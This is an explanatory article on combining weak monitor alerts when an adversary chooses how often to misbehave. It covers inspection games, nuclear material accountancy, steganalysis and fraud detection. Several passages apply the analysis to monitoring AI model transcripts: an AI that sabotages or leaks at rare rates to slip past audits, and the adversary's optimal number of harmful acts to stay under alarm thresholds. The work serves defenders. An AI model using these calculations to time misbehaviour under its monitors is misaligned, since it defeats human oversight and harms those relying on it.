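# Combining weak monitor alerts when the adversary chooses how often to misbehave

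## What does it mean for an adversary to choose its misbehaviour rate?

A monitor is any procedure that scores each *instance* it inspects, with higher scores for those that look more suspicious. An instance may be a credit-card order, a transcript of an AI model's work or one accounting period at a nuclear plant. The monitor issues an *alert* when a score passes its own cut-off. A single alert from a weak monitor is poor evidence because harmless instances also trigger alerts, but many scores together can give good evidence that something is wrong somewhere. The defender, whoever is watching for misbehaviour, therefore judges a *pool* of n instances at once. A *fusion rule* combines the pool's scores or alerts into one decision, and an *alarm* is the decision that misbehaviour has occurred.

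How well a fusion rule works depends on the *misbehaviour rate*, ε, the share of instances in which the adversary misbehaves. A doctor screening for a disease can treat its prevalence as fixed, but an adversary who knows about the monitoring can choose ε. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when a state may be removing material from its declared stock, police when a suspect may have hidden messages somewhere in thousands of pictures, and online shops when fraudsters learn which orders get through. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) points out that an AI model could also misbehave with a probability low enough for a limited audit to miss it, but high enough that it would eventually misbehave in use.

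### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a company pools 10,000 transcripts of an AI model's work, and its monitor alerts on 1% of harmless transcripts and 50% of harmful ones. (Real pools can be far larger. The trade outlet IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months.) If every transcript is harmless, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 alerts. If the transcripts are also independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10.

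Now suppose the adversary misbehaves in 20 of the transcripts, so ε is 0.2%. Those 20 produce about 10 alerts, raising the expected total to about 110. That is one standard deviation above normal, and a pool with no misbehaviour reaches it about one time in six. Reading the flagged transcripts one by one is also slow, since only about 9% of them are harmful.

Two probabilities describe how a fusion rule performs. The *false-alarm probability*, α, is the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, and the *detection probability* is the chance of an alarm when there is misbehaviour. If the company raises an alarm at 117 alerts or more, α is about 5%. With the same monitor and threshold, the detection probability is only about 25% if there are 20 harmful transcripts but above 99% if there are 100, so an adversary that limits itself to 20 will usually go undetected.

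People have long misread counts of this kind. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story that the statistician John Tukey used in teaching. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 came out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone should have produced 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to measure the excess in standard deviations. With K alerts among n instances, and a share q of harmless instances that trigger an alert, the excess is

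z = (K − nq) / √(nq(1 − q)).

Tukey suggested treating a value of about 2 or more as a sign that the results as a whole mean something. The 20 harmful transcripts give a value of about 1. (Repeating the comparison at every cut-off, instead of only one, leads to the fusion rule called higher criticism.)

An alert throws away information, because a score just over the cut-off counts the same as an enormous one. A *p-value* keeps that information. It is the probability that a harmless instance would score at least as high as the one observed. If harmless scores follow the normal bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a score x has the p-value

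p = P(Z > x),

where Z is a random draw from that curve. A score of 2.33 has a p-value of 0.01, so 2.33 is the cut-off at which 1% of harmless transcripts trigger an alert. If half the harmful transcripts also pass it, their scores must centre on 2.33. This distance is the *strength* of an act, μ: how far one act of misbehaviour moves the score, in standard deviations of harmless scores.

### Why the best rule depends on the rate

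The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable an observation is under two explanations. For a score x it is

L(x) = (probability of x if harmful) / (probability of x if harmless),

with probability densities in place of probabilities when scores are continuous. An alert in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and the absence of an alert has one of 0.50/0.99, or about 0.51. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the result that makes this number central to testing. Fix the false-alarm probability at α. Then no rule has a higher detection probability than the one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of all the data passes a threshold, with the threshold set to give α. The lemma has a condition, though: both explanations must be fully specified. "Some misbehaviour, at some rate" is not a full specification.

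In a pool, each instance is harmful with probability ε and harmless otherwise. If instances are independent, the ratio for the whole pool is a product over all n of them:

Λ = ∏ [(1 − ε) + ε L(xᵢ)].

Every factor in Λ depends on the unknown rate ε. With plain alerts from a single monitor, counting the alerts is still the best way to use them at every rate. Each alert multiplies Λ by 1 + 49ε and each non-alert multiplies it by slightly less than 1, so more alerts always mean a larger Λ. Once the defender uses the scores themselves, the best way to combine them depends on ε.

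For normal scores, L(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2). If the adversary misbehaves a little in every instance (ε = 1), the logarithm of Λ is μ times the sum of the scores, minus a constant. The best rule is therefore the *sum test*, which adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total is too high. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) derives the same result as part of a series showing that each common way of combining p-values is optimal against some particular pattern of misbehaviour.

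Suppose instead that the adversary misbehaves in one action in 10,000, but blatantly, with μ = 6. Each factor in the product now stays close to 1 until L(x) is as large as 1/ε, which happens at a score of about 4.5. Ordinary scores contribute almost nothing and the decision depends on the most extreme ones, so a rule that considers only the largest score does nearly as well as the full calculation. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy think that rule is hard to justify in practice, and find it exactly optimal only under the odd assumption that all the other scores are harmless draws cut off below the largest. However, Donoho and Jin prove that in very large pools of normal scores with a few strong acts among them, the largest score detects everything the ideal likelihood ratio can, provided the acts are rare enough.

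The rules differ greatly in detection probability. The table compares them for three ways of misbehaving in the pool of 10,000, with normal scores. Every rule is set to a false-alarm probability of about 5%, so a detection probability near 5% is no better than chance.

| Misbehaviour | Sum of scores | Number of alerts | Largest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 acts of strength 0.03 | 91% | 21% | 6% |
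| 20 acts of strength 2.33 | 12% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 act of strength 6 | 6% | 6% | 95% |

The top row shows *faint-and-many* misbehaviour and the bottom row shows *blatant-and-few*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes the same distinction for nuclear material in its safeguards glossary. It defines "protracted diversion" as the removal of material in a series of small amounts that add up over an accounting period, and "abrupt diversion" as the removal of a large amount in a single action. The IAEA checks for protracted diversion by balancing material accounts, and for abrupt diversion by carrying out inspections between the regular stocktakings.

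### Why a past estimate of the rate does not help

Estimating ε and μ from past cases, putting the estimates into Λ and applying the lemma is sound if nature sets the misbehaviour rate, but not if an adversary chooses it. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) illustrates the difference by comparing rain with the police. Someone without an umbrella can use the probability of rain to decide whether to go out, because rain does not depend on who goes out. A driver in a hurry cannot treat the probability of meeting a patrol in the same way, because the police patrol more when drivers speed and less when they do not. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if he is alone on the island until he finds a footprint.

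The same reasoning applies to the inspector. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses the example of ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and checking one passenger costs €1.50. Passengers gain nothing by dodging the fare if the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. The transport company gains nothing by changing the number of checks if 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers travel without a ticket. At these two rates, neither side has a reason to change. If a manager sees from the records that only 2.5% of passengers cheat, concludes that cheating is a minor problem and cuts the checks to 2%, the expected fine drops to €1.20 and every passenger who cares only about money stops paying. The 2.5% estimate was accurate, but only for how passengers behaved under the old rate of checks.

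In both games, the inspector's costs and gains determine the violation rate. Tsebelis shows that a heavier penalty for speeding reduces speeding only in the short run. The police respond by patrolling less, and once both sides have adjusted, the amount of speeding is the same as before. In Munich, a heavier fine does reduce cheating, but only because the company keeps the money and so has more reason to check.

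An adversary can respond to fusion rules in the same kind of way. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, studied a person who must hide a fixed amount of secret data in a collection of pictures and can choose how many pictures to use. If the defender counts the pictures with a positive score, the best plan is to fill a few pictures completely. If the defender averages the scores, the number of pictures used makes no difference. If the defender estimates the rate and strength from the collection itself and computes a likelihood ratio, the best plan is to spread a small amount of data over every picture but concentrate a large amount in a few. Ker's trials on 14,000 photographs agreed with the theory for counting and averaging. For the likelihood ratio, they confirmed that large amounts are best concentrated, but they could not use amounts small enough to fully test the switch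 to spreading.

*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that merges several risk scores for each order and decides whether to pass the order or send it to an investigator. According to the paper, fraudsters probe for gaps, and fraudulent orders then gather just below the threshold for investigation. The system therefore gives extra weight to orders near the threshold when it learns from new cases. This helps it follow the adversary, but only as fast as the defender finds out which orders were fraudulent.

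Past data still show how harmless instances score, which the defender needs to work out any false-alarm probability. They also capture unplanned violations, such as those of Munich passengers who leave their monthly tickets at home. For planned violations, relying on an old estimate can be worse than having none, because a likelihood ratio tuned to the wrong rate and strength may fail altogether, as Donoho and Jin warn. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat inspection as a statistical test in which one party can manipulate the data. A natural aim in such a contest is a minimax rule, which makes the worst result over all the adversary's choices as good as possible.

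### Three kinds of harm

What counts as the worst result depends on what the adversary is trying to achieve, and so does the range of rates worth choosing.

*Harm that adds up* grows with every act, as with fraud losses or data leaked in small pieces. A defender who cannot detect low rates of misbehaviour can still limit this harm by making high rates too risky. If each act does the same amount of damage, an adversary who drops from 100 acts to 20 to stay hidden does a fifth of the damage.

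With *harm that needs a critical total*, the adversary gains nothing until the amounts it takes add up to a certain sum. For example, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which includes an allowance for losses in manufacture. An adversary that needs such a total cannot avoid detection by taking less, and can choose only how to divide the total into separate acts. If each act moves the score in proportion to the amount taken, the division has no effect on the sum test. Ten thousand acts of strength 0.03 and 50 acts of strength 6 both add 300 to a sum whose standard deviation is 100. A test on the largest score would almost certainly detect the 50 large acts but almost never the 10,000 small ones.

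Pooled evidence works worst when a single act is enough to cause the harm. An AI agent that needs to sabotage a system or leak a password only once can keep its rate as low as it likes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts finds no misbehaviour about 90% of the time, yet ten million later transcripts would contain about 1,000 harmful ones. Counting alerts hardly helps, because one harmful transcript in the pool of 10,000 raises the expected count by half an alert, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Detection then depends almost entirely on how much that one act raises the monitor's score for its transcript, and an alarm prevents the harm only if it comes before the act takes effect.

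## How is the contest modelled, and what does a solved case look like?

Modelling monitoring as a game requires specifying what each side can choose, what it knows when it chooses, and what it stands to gain. The defender chooses a fusion rule, and the adversary chooses how many instances to misbehave in, which ones, and how strongly. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) sets up a typical version. The defender may use any rule that keeps the false-alarm probability under a fixed limit, and the attacker may distort the data up to a fixed amount. The payoff is the probability of a miss, which the attacker tries to maximise and the defender tries to minimise.

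The contest is modelled as a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Both players know the available strategies and the payoffs, but each chooses without seeing the other's choice. A cautious defender would instead assume that the adversary has found out the fusion rule and responds to it. In some games, including the nuclear accounting game solved below, this extra knowledge gives the adversary no advantage.

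### Why the payoff must include harm

If the adversary's only aim is to escape detection, its best plan is to misbehave very rarely. As the misbehaviour rate ε falls towards zero, the pool looks more and more like a harmless one, and the detection probability of every fusion rule falls towards its false-alarm probability α. No rule can guarantee a detection probability above α against such an adversary, so even the best detector has no better worst case than ignoring the scores and raising an alarm at random with probability α.

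The problem arises because the payoff gives the adversary full credit for misbehaviour too small to matter. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) describes the general case, in which no test can separate "harmless" from "harmful" in the worst case if the same distribution is possible under both. The model therefore has to keep the two sets of distributions apart, for example by requiring a minimum amount of misbehaviour, such as the critical total in a nuclear diversion. The distortion limit in the game of Tondi and colleagues has a similar effect, because their attacker starts with incriminating data and can make only limited changes to disguise it.

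The payoff can also include the harm done. Mallik and Reeves (2009), in *Sequential Methods to Detect Material Losses*, look for the inspection rule that minimises the largest expected amount of material that a thief could divert. A payoff of this kind changes the rate the adversary chooses. In the pool of 10,000 transcripts, the company raised an alarm at 117 alerts or more. Suppose each harmful transcript does one unit of damage and an alarm lets the company undo all of it. With 10 harmful transcripts, the expected damage that survives is about 9 units. With 60, it is about 7, because the company nearly always notices. The adversary does best with about 30, a rate of 0.3%, which gives a 43% chance of an alarm and leaves about 17 units of expected damage.

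### When it does not matter who moves first

An inspector has time to search one of two storerooms, and an operator hides contraband in one of them. If the inspector must announce the room in advance, the operator uses the other and the detection probability is 0. If the inspector learns the operator's choice before searching, the detection probability is 1, so whoever moves second wins.

Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to pick the room. This is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. The detection probability is then one half wherever the contraband is, even if the inspector announces the plan, as long as nobody sees the result of the toss before the search. The operator can also hold the detection probability to one half against any search plan by tossing a coin to decide where to hide the contraband. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy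 alone, so this pair of strategies is a *saddle point*.

Write D(s, m) for the detection probability when the defender uses rule s and the adversary plays m. A pair (s\*, m\*) is a saddle point if, for every other rule s and every other plan m,

D(s, m\*) ≤ D(s\*, m\*) ≤ D(s\*, m).

The right-hand inequality makes D(s\*, m\*) a guarantee for the defender: no plan pushes the detection probability below it. The left-hand inequality makes the same number a ceiling, because an adversary that plays m\* never faces a higher one. Guarantee and ceiling coincide, so s\* is a minimax rule. The defender could publish it in the newspaper and be no worse off. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a saddle point once both sides may randomise. (Some inspection games need that randomness and others, including the one below, do not.)

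In a detection game, each plan the adversary might choose gives the scores a different probability distribution. The *least favourable distribution* is the one hardest to tell from harmless data. Fauß and colleagues explain that when a saddle point exists, the minimax rule is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test against this distribution. The Neyman-Pearson lemma could not be applied to the vague hypothesis that the adversary misbehaves in some way, but it applies here because the least favourable distribution is fully specified.

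Peter Huber found the first important solution of this type in 1965, for data in which a fraction of the observations may be arbitrary outliers. His minimax test is a likelihood-ratio test that clips each observation's contribution at an upper and a lower limit. But *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points to cases where no minimax robust test exists, such as when the defender describes uncertainty by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are.

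Fauß and colleagues also note that minimax rules often perform equally well against everything the adversary might do. A practical way to look for a minimax rule is therefore to find one whose detection probability does not depend on the adversary's plan, then check whether it is the best possible rule against at least one plan. If it is, both inequalities hold and the rule is minimax.

### The material accountancy game

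Nuclear inspectors measure a plant's inventory of nuclear material at the start of a period, add the net flow into the plant and subtract the inventory at the end. The result, called the *material unaccounted for*, would be zero if nobody had taken anything and every measurement were perfect. In practice, measurement errors scatter it around zero, or around the missing amount if material has been taken.

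*Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) analyses n such periods in a row. Each period is an instance, and its balance xᵢ is the score. Before the first period, the operator decides whether to comply or to divert a total amount M. An operator who diverts also decides how to split M into non-negative amounts m₁, …, mₙ. The inspector sees all n balances and decides once, at the end, whether to raise an alarm. M is a critical mass, meaning that diverting less neither benefits the operator nor harms the inspector, and diverting more adds no further benefit or harm.

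The errors follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which both sides know. Its diagonal holds the variance of each balance, and its other entries hold the covariances between balances. Consecutive balances are negatively correlated because they share a stocktaking. If the inspectors overestimate the inventory at the end of March, the March balance comes out too low and the April balance too high by the same amount.

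Let **1** be a column vector of n ones and **1'** its transpose. Then **1'**Σ**1** is the sum of all entries of Σ, which equals the variance of the sum of the balances. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and U is its inverse, so U(0.95) is about 1.645. The theorem has three parts, all for a fixed false-alarm probability α.

- The sum test is minimax. The inspector raises an alarm when x₁ + … + xₙ exceeds √(**1'**Σ**1**) · U(1 − α).
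- The operator's worst division, from the inspector's point of view, is m\* = M Σ**1** / (**1'**Σ**1**).
- The detection probability at this saddle point is Φ( M/√(**1'**Σ**1**) − U(1 − α) ).

Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, gives a full proof, which comes down to two steps.

**The sum has the same power against every division.** If the operator removes m₁, …, mₙ, the sum of the balances is normal with mean m₁ + … + mₙ = M and variance **1'**Σ**1**. The sum therefore passes the threshold with probability Φ( M/√(**1'**Σ**1**) − U(1 − α) ) however the operator divides M, so the inspector is guaranteed that chance of detection.

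**Against the worst division, no rule beats the sum.** For normal errors, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a removal m and no removal is

m'Σ⁻¹x − ½ m'Σ⁻¹m,

where x is the list of balances. Put m\* in place of m. The Σ in m\* cancels the Σ⁻¹, and the first term becomes M/(**1'**Σ**1**) times the plain sum x₁ + … + xₙ. The second term is a constant. A larger sum therefore always means a larger likelihood ratio, so the likelihood-ratio test against m\* *is* the sum test. By the lemma of Neyman and Pearson, no rule with the same α has a higher detection probability against m\*. An operator who plays m\* thus holds the inspector down to exactly the figure that the sum test guarantees.

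The formula for m\* is derived by assuming that the inspector already knows how the operator divides the total M among the periods. The best test then has a detection probability of Φ( √(m'Σ⁻¹m) − U(1 − α) ), so the operator makes m'Σ⁻¹m as small as the total M allows. To do this, the operator takes from each period in proportion to the covariance between the error in that period's balance and the error in the total. If the periods are independent and equally precise, the operator takes the same amount from each.

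The worst division is less obvious for real accounts. When the inspector adds the balances, every intermediate stocktaking cancels, leaving the opening inventory, all the flows and the closing inventory. With four periods, a variance of 1 for each stocktaking error and a variance of 0.25 for each flow error, the worst division puts about 42% of M in the first period, 8% in each of the middle two and 42% in the last. The errors in the opening and closing stocktakings never cancel, so a loss is hardest to detect in the first and last periods.

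These shares are never negative in material accounting, because the covariance of each balance with the total is at least the variance of that period's flow. Under other error structures the formula may give a negative share. An operator cannot remove a negative amount, so the theorem then no longer holds as stated. Avenhaus and Zamir work out such a case for two periods. If the first balance is much more precise than the second, and the negative correlation is strong enough, the operator removes the whole amount in the second period.

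### Four periods in numbers

Suppose the critical total is M = 4, α = 5%, and there are four independent periods, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of 2, and the inspector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 2 × 1.645 = 3.29. The detection probability is Φ(4/2 − 1.645) = Φ(0.355), or about 64%.

A more natural-looking procedure is to test each period's balance as it comes in and raise an alarm if any balance is too high. To keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%, the probability for each period can be only 1.27%, since 0.9873⁴ ≈ 0.95. That puts each threshold at 2.23. The last column of the table shows a cruder alternative, in which an inspector convinced that the theft will come in period 1 tests only the first balance.

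| Division of the total | Sum of all four | Separate thresholds | Period 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 64% | 37% | 26% |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 64% | 66% | 64% |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| 0, 0, 4, 0 | 64% | 96% | 5% |

An operator who knows that the inspector uses separate thresholds will split the material evenly, so that procedure guarantees a detection probability of only 37%. Avenhaus found in numerical examples that when inspectors test each period separately, dividing the year into more periods lowers the guaranteed detection probability. If some periods have better measurements than others, then in equilibrium the operator takes little in the well-measured periods, and the inspector, expecting this, checks those periods rather loosely.

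Despite its guarantee, the sum test does 32 percentage points worse than separate thresholds against a single large removal. People often criticise minimax rules as too pessimistic, and Fauß and colleagues accept this where the defender can estimate the unknown quantities reliably and quickly. That would favour estimation against a fixed opponent, but here the operator can change the division as soon as the inspector adapts to it, so pessimism is easier to defend. The minimax rule does assume a competent operator, however. A thief who doesn't understand the accounts and takes everything at once is more likely to escape detection under it than under separate thresholds.

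The solution also depends on how the operator is allowed to divide the amount. Suppose the operator must take it all at once and can only choose the period, perhaps at random. Avenhaus shows that the sum is still minimax among rules that add the balances with fixed weights, and that the expected removal in each period is the same as in the worst division. Separate thresholds, which are not such a rule, reach 96% in this example. When Avenhaus allows every possible rule, the problem has no closed-form solution even for two periods, and simulations showed that the operator's best probabilities depend on α.

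### Will the operator cheat at all?

In the game so far, α is fixed and the operator has already decided to divert. Avenhaus and Zamir embed this *inner game* in an *outer game* that determines both α and the probability of cheating. The outer game is not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts both sides. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Operator complies | Operator diverts M |
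|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

The payoffs are scaled so that the operator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 from an undetected diversion. The operator loses *b* if caught and a smaller amount, *h*, from a false alarm. The inspector loses *e* from a false alarm and *a* from a detected diversion, where *e* and *a* are both below 1.

In the inner game, α is fixed. An operator who diverts wants the probability of a miss, β, to be as high as possible whatever the penalty, and the inspector wants it as low as possible. Avenhaus proves that solving this game for each α and then solving the outer game gives an equilibrium of the whole. This answered critics who had complained that nobody would ever know the payoffs in a nuclear dispute. Avenhaus agrees that the payoffs are hard to quantify, but an authority that fixes α by convention needs only the inner game,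 where they do not appear.

To solve the outer game, compare the operator's two options. Complying costs hα on average, from false alarms. Diverting brings 1 with probability β and −b otherwise, an average of (1 + b)β − b. If diverting paid better, the operator would always divert, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and diverting would stop paying. If complying paid better, the inspector would have no reason ever to raise an alarm, and diverting would be safe. In equilibrium the two options must therefore be equal, which gives

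β = (b − hα) / (1 + b).

The inner game gives a second relation between α and β: β = Φ( U(1 − α) − M/√(**1'**Σ**1**) ). The curves of the two relations cross once, and Avenhaus and Zamir prove that α, β and the probability of cheating are unique.

The probability of cheating, γ, follows from the inspector's side. When the sum lands exactly on the threshold, the inspector must be indifferent between raising an alarm and staying silent. An alarm costs e if the operator complied and saves 1 − a if not, so

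γ/(1 − γ) × L = e/(1 − a),

where L is the likelihood ratio at the threshold. A higher threshold makes L larger, because a sum that high is stronger evidence of theft. Cheating then has to be rarer for the inspector to remain undecided.

The next table applies this to the four-period example, with h = 0.5, e = 0.2 and a = 0.5 chosen for illustration.

| Penalty b | False-alarm probability α | Detection probability | Probability of cheating γ |
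|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% | 64% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 51% | 5% |
| 9 | 0.05% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 99 | 0.0008% | 1% | 0.05% |

A heavy penalty lets the inspector make false alarms extremely rare. With b = 9, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain from the 90% chance of success, so most of the deterrence comes from the penalty rather than the test.

Avenhaus and Zamir computed a two-period version in which early removals do the inspector some extra damage and any alarm, true or false, carries a penalty of b for the operator. As they raised b from 0.4 to 6 in one series, the false-alarm probability fell from 50% to 1.7%, the probability of a miss rose from 14% to 84%, and the probability of cheating fell from 87% to 41%. The probability that a diversion would both occur and go undetected first rose from 12% to 38%, because the increase in misses outweighed the drop in cheating,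 and then fell only to 35% at the highest penalty.

A second series varied a, the inspector's own loss from exposing a diversion. When an exposed diversion is almost as embarrassing as an undetected one, the inspector is reluctant to raise an alarm. Increasing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the probability of cheating from 6% to 84%, while α and β hardly changed. Tsebelis's model of speeding drivers shows the same pattern.

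### Announcing the rule first

The order of play matters in the outer game, although it made no difference in the inner one. If the inspector publicly commits to the equilibrium threshold before the operator decides anything, the operator is still indifferent between diverting and complying, but Avenhaus and Zamir report that the operator complies in the only equilibrium of this version. If the inspector sets a slightly stricter threshold, the operator strictly prefers to comply. In the example with b = 1, the inspector's expected loss drops from about 0.044 to 0.005, and almost all of the remaining loss comes from false alarms. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also finds that this ability to commit, called inspector leadership, raises the inspector's payoff.

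The inspector's commitment has to be believable. Once the operator has complied, every alarm is false, so an inspector free to reconsider would rather ignore a high total. Leadership therefore works best for an institution that has bound itself to act on its thresholds, even when it suspects that the announcement has already deterred the operator.

### Adversaries that penalties do not deter

All of this depends on the adversary actually feeling the penalty b. Suppose an inspector tunes the test to a penalty of 9, but the operator feels a penalty of only 1. The test catches 10% of diversions, a rational rate if the operator can be deterred. But diverting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to this operator and complying is worth roughly nothing, so the operator diverts every time and succeeds nine times in ten.

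The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* raises this problem in the case of terrorist groups. Political pressure does not work on them, they may evade capture for a long time, and it may be too late to stop them once they have enough material. Detection after the fact threatens a state with sanctions, but it may achieve nothing against such a group.

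As b and h both shrink towards zero, the indifference condition requires β to shrink towards zero too. With overlapping normal distributions, the defender would then have to raise an alarm almost every time. Deterrence can then no longer be used to choose α. The defender has to return to the inner game, decide how many false alarms are tolerable given the harm at stake, and judge the system by its detection probability alone. For a false-alarm probability of 0.1% and a detection probability of 95%, M must be about 4.7 times the standard deviation of the total. In the four-period example, M is only 2 times the standard deviation, so measurement errors would have to shrink to less than half their present size.

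### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption that the inspector knows the total, M, is the mildest one, because the sum test's threshold does not depend on M. The inspector can run the same test without knowing M, and it is minimax for every total. Only the guarantee changes with M, and in the four-period example it is 26% when M is 2, 64% when M is 4 and 91% when M is 6.

The critical mass assumption can also be relaxed. Suppose every stolen gram does harm and an alarm recovers everything. The operator then also chooses the total to steal. With the same α, the operator's best choice is about 2.9, which carries a 42% chance of detection and leaves about 1.7 on average. The sum test is still minimax because the same two steps apply at that total. The result changes much more if an alarm comes too late to recover anything, since the inspector in this model waits until the last period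 before deciding.

Avenhaus and Zamir tested whether the inspector waits only because the model requires it. They let the inspector raise an alarm after the first of two periods and found that, if early detection has no extra value, the inspector in equilibrium still waits and tests the sum. If early detection does have extra value, the inspector sometimes stops the game early. In that version, the operator can abandon a half-finished diversion but never does so in the equilibrium they computed. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) considers an endless series of periods with payoffs discounted over time. It replaces α and β with the average waiting times until an alarm under legal and illegal behaviour.

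Only half of the proof needs normal errors. The sum has equal power against every division whatever the error distribution, as long as a removal adds to the balance and leaves the errors unchanged. But the claim that no other rule does better against the worst division requires the likelihood ratio to depend on the data only through the sum, and with heavy-tailed errors it generally does not. An inspector who suspects occasional wild measurements might prefer to clip each balance, as in Huber's test. Clipping prevents one faulty scale from setting off the alarm, but it also limits how much one large theft can add to the total, so the detection probability again depends on how the operator divides the material.

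In the accounting game, intermediate stocktakings cancel, so cutting a year into more periods adds no noise to the total. Scores from most monitors lack this unusual advantage for the inspector. If the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the sum of n scores grows as √n, and an adversary with more instances to hide in can spread the same total more thinly. A total of 4 guarantees a detection probability of 64% over 4 instances, 26% over 16 and 11% over 100. To keep the probability at 64%, the total would have to grow as √n.

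## How much misbehaviour can hide in a large pool of instances?

In the accounting game, the total an operator can take with a fixed chance of escaping the sum test grows as √n. A similar limit applies to an adversary that commits separate acts in a pool of transcripts. With the monitor from the earlier example, the number of harmless alerts varies by about 10 in a pool of 10,000 and by about 100 in a pool of 1,000,000. A pool a hundred times larger can therefore hide only about ten times as many extra alerts. Because the number of acts that can be hidden grows as √n, the misbehaviour rate ε must fall as 1/√n. Researchers who study hidden communication call this the *square-root law*.

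### Deriving the law

Each instance with score x contributes a factor of (1 − ε) + εL(x) to the pool's likelihood ratio Λ. This factor equals 1 + εg(x), where g(x) = L(x) − 1. Over harmless instances, g averages to zero. The average of its square is the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = E₀[g(x)²],

where E₀ means an average over harmless instances. It is zero if harmful and harmless instances score alike, and it grows as their scores separate.

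The average evidence in one instance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, the mean of the log-likelihood ratio when misbehaviour is going on. Written as an average over harmless instances, it is

D = E₀[(1 + εg) log(1 + εg)].

For small ε, log(1 + εg) is close to εg − ε²g²/2, so the product inside the average is close to εg + ε²g²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

D ≈ ε²χ²/2.

Halving the rate of misbehaviour, ε, cuts the evidence per instance to a quarter. Evidence from independent instances adds up, so a pool of n instances, of which k = εn are harmful, gives a total of about nε²χ²/2, or k²χ²/(2n). This total stays the same as the pool grows if k grows in proportion to √n.

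Applying Pinsker's inequality to the total shows that, under any fusion rule, the detection probability can exceed the false-alarm probability α by at most about (k/2)√(χ²/n). If k grows more slowly than √n, even the best rule does no better than guessing in the limit.

Under the same law, the defender can detect the misbehaviour by adding up g(xᵢ) over the pool if k grows faster than √n. The k acts raise the expected sum by kχ², and the standard deviation of the sum is about √(nχ²), so the acts shift the sum by k√(χ²/n) standard deviations. This shift grows without limit as n increases, and the detection probability approaches 1.

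*Whispering Secrets in a Crowd* (2024) applies the same expansion to two hidden senders on one channel, adding their rates before squaring. Two adversaries that misbehave at the same rate, with the same effect on the scores, therefore leave four times as much evidence as one.

Much of this theory comes from radio. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, considered a sender whose signal reaches both a receiver and a warden through random noise. In most practical situations, the sender can get about √n bits through in n uses of the channel while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If the sender tries to send more, either the warden is certain to notice in the long run or the receiver makes errors. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains this limit by the sender's total power, which can be at most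 on the order of √n over n uses because a warden who knows the noise level could detect anything larger with a simple power meter.

### The adversary's best number of acts

The monitor in the running example alerts on 1% of harmless transcripts and 50% of harmful ones. An alert has g = 49 and a non-alert has g = −0.495, so

χ² = 0.01 × 49² + 0.99 × 0.495² ≈ 24.3.

In a pool of 10,000, k harmful transcripts raise the expected count of alerts by k√(24.3/10,000) standard deviations, or about 0.049k. With α at 5%, the company raises an alarm when the count is at least 1.645 standard deviations above normal, so it misses the misbehaviour with probability roughly Φ(1.645 − 0.049k).

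If an alarm again undoes all the damage, the adversary wants to maximise the number of acts times the chance of a miss, k × Φ(1.645 − 0.049k). Writing t for the shift 0.049k and φ for the normal density, the maximum is where

Φ(1.645 − t) = t φ(1.645 − t),

which gives t ≈ 1.46, or about 30 acts, in line with the direct count of alerts in the previous section. The adversary does not need to be precise, since any number from 27 to 33 leaves about 17.

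The best shift t does not depend on the size of the pool, so the chance of an alarm is about 43% in every row of this table.

| Transcripts in the pool | Best number of acts | Misbehaviour rate | Expected acts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 297 | 0.03% | 170 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,967 | 0.003% | 1,700 |

The table shows that as the pool grows, an adversary can hide fewer bad acts per transcript but more in total, and the total is what matters when harm adds up. An adversary that must commit 100 acts to reach its goal needs a pool of about 114,000 transcripts to keep the same 43% chance of an alarm.

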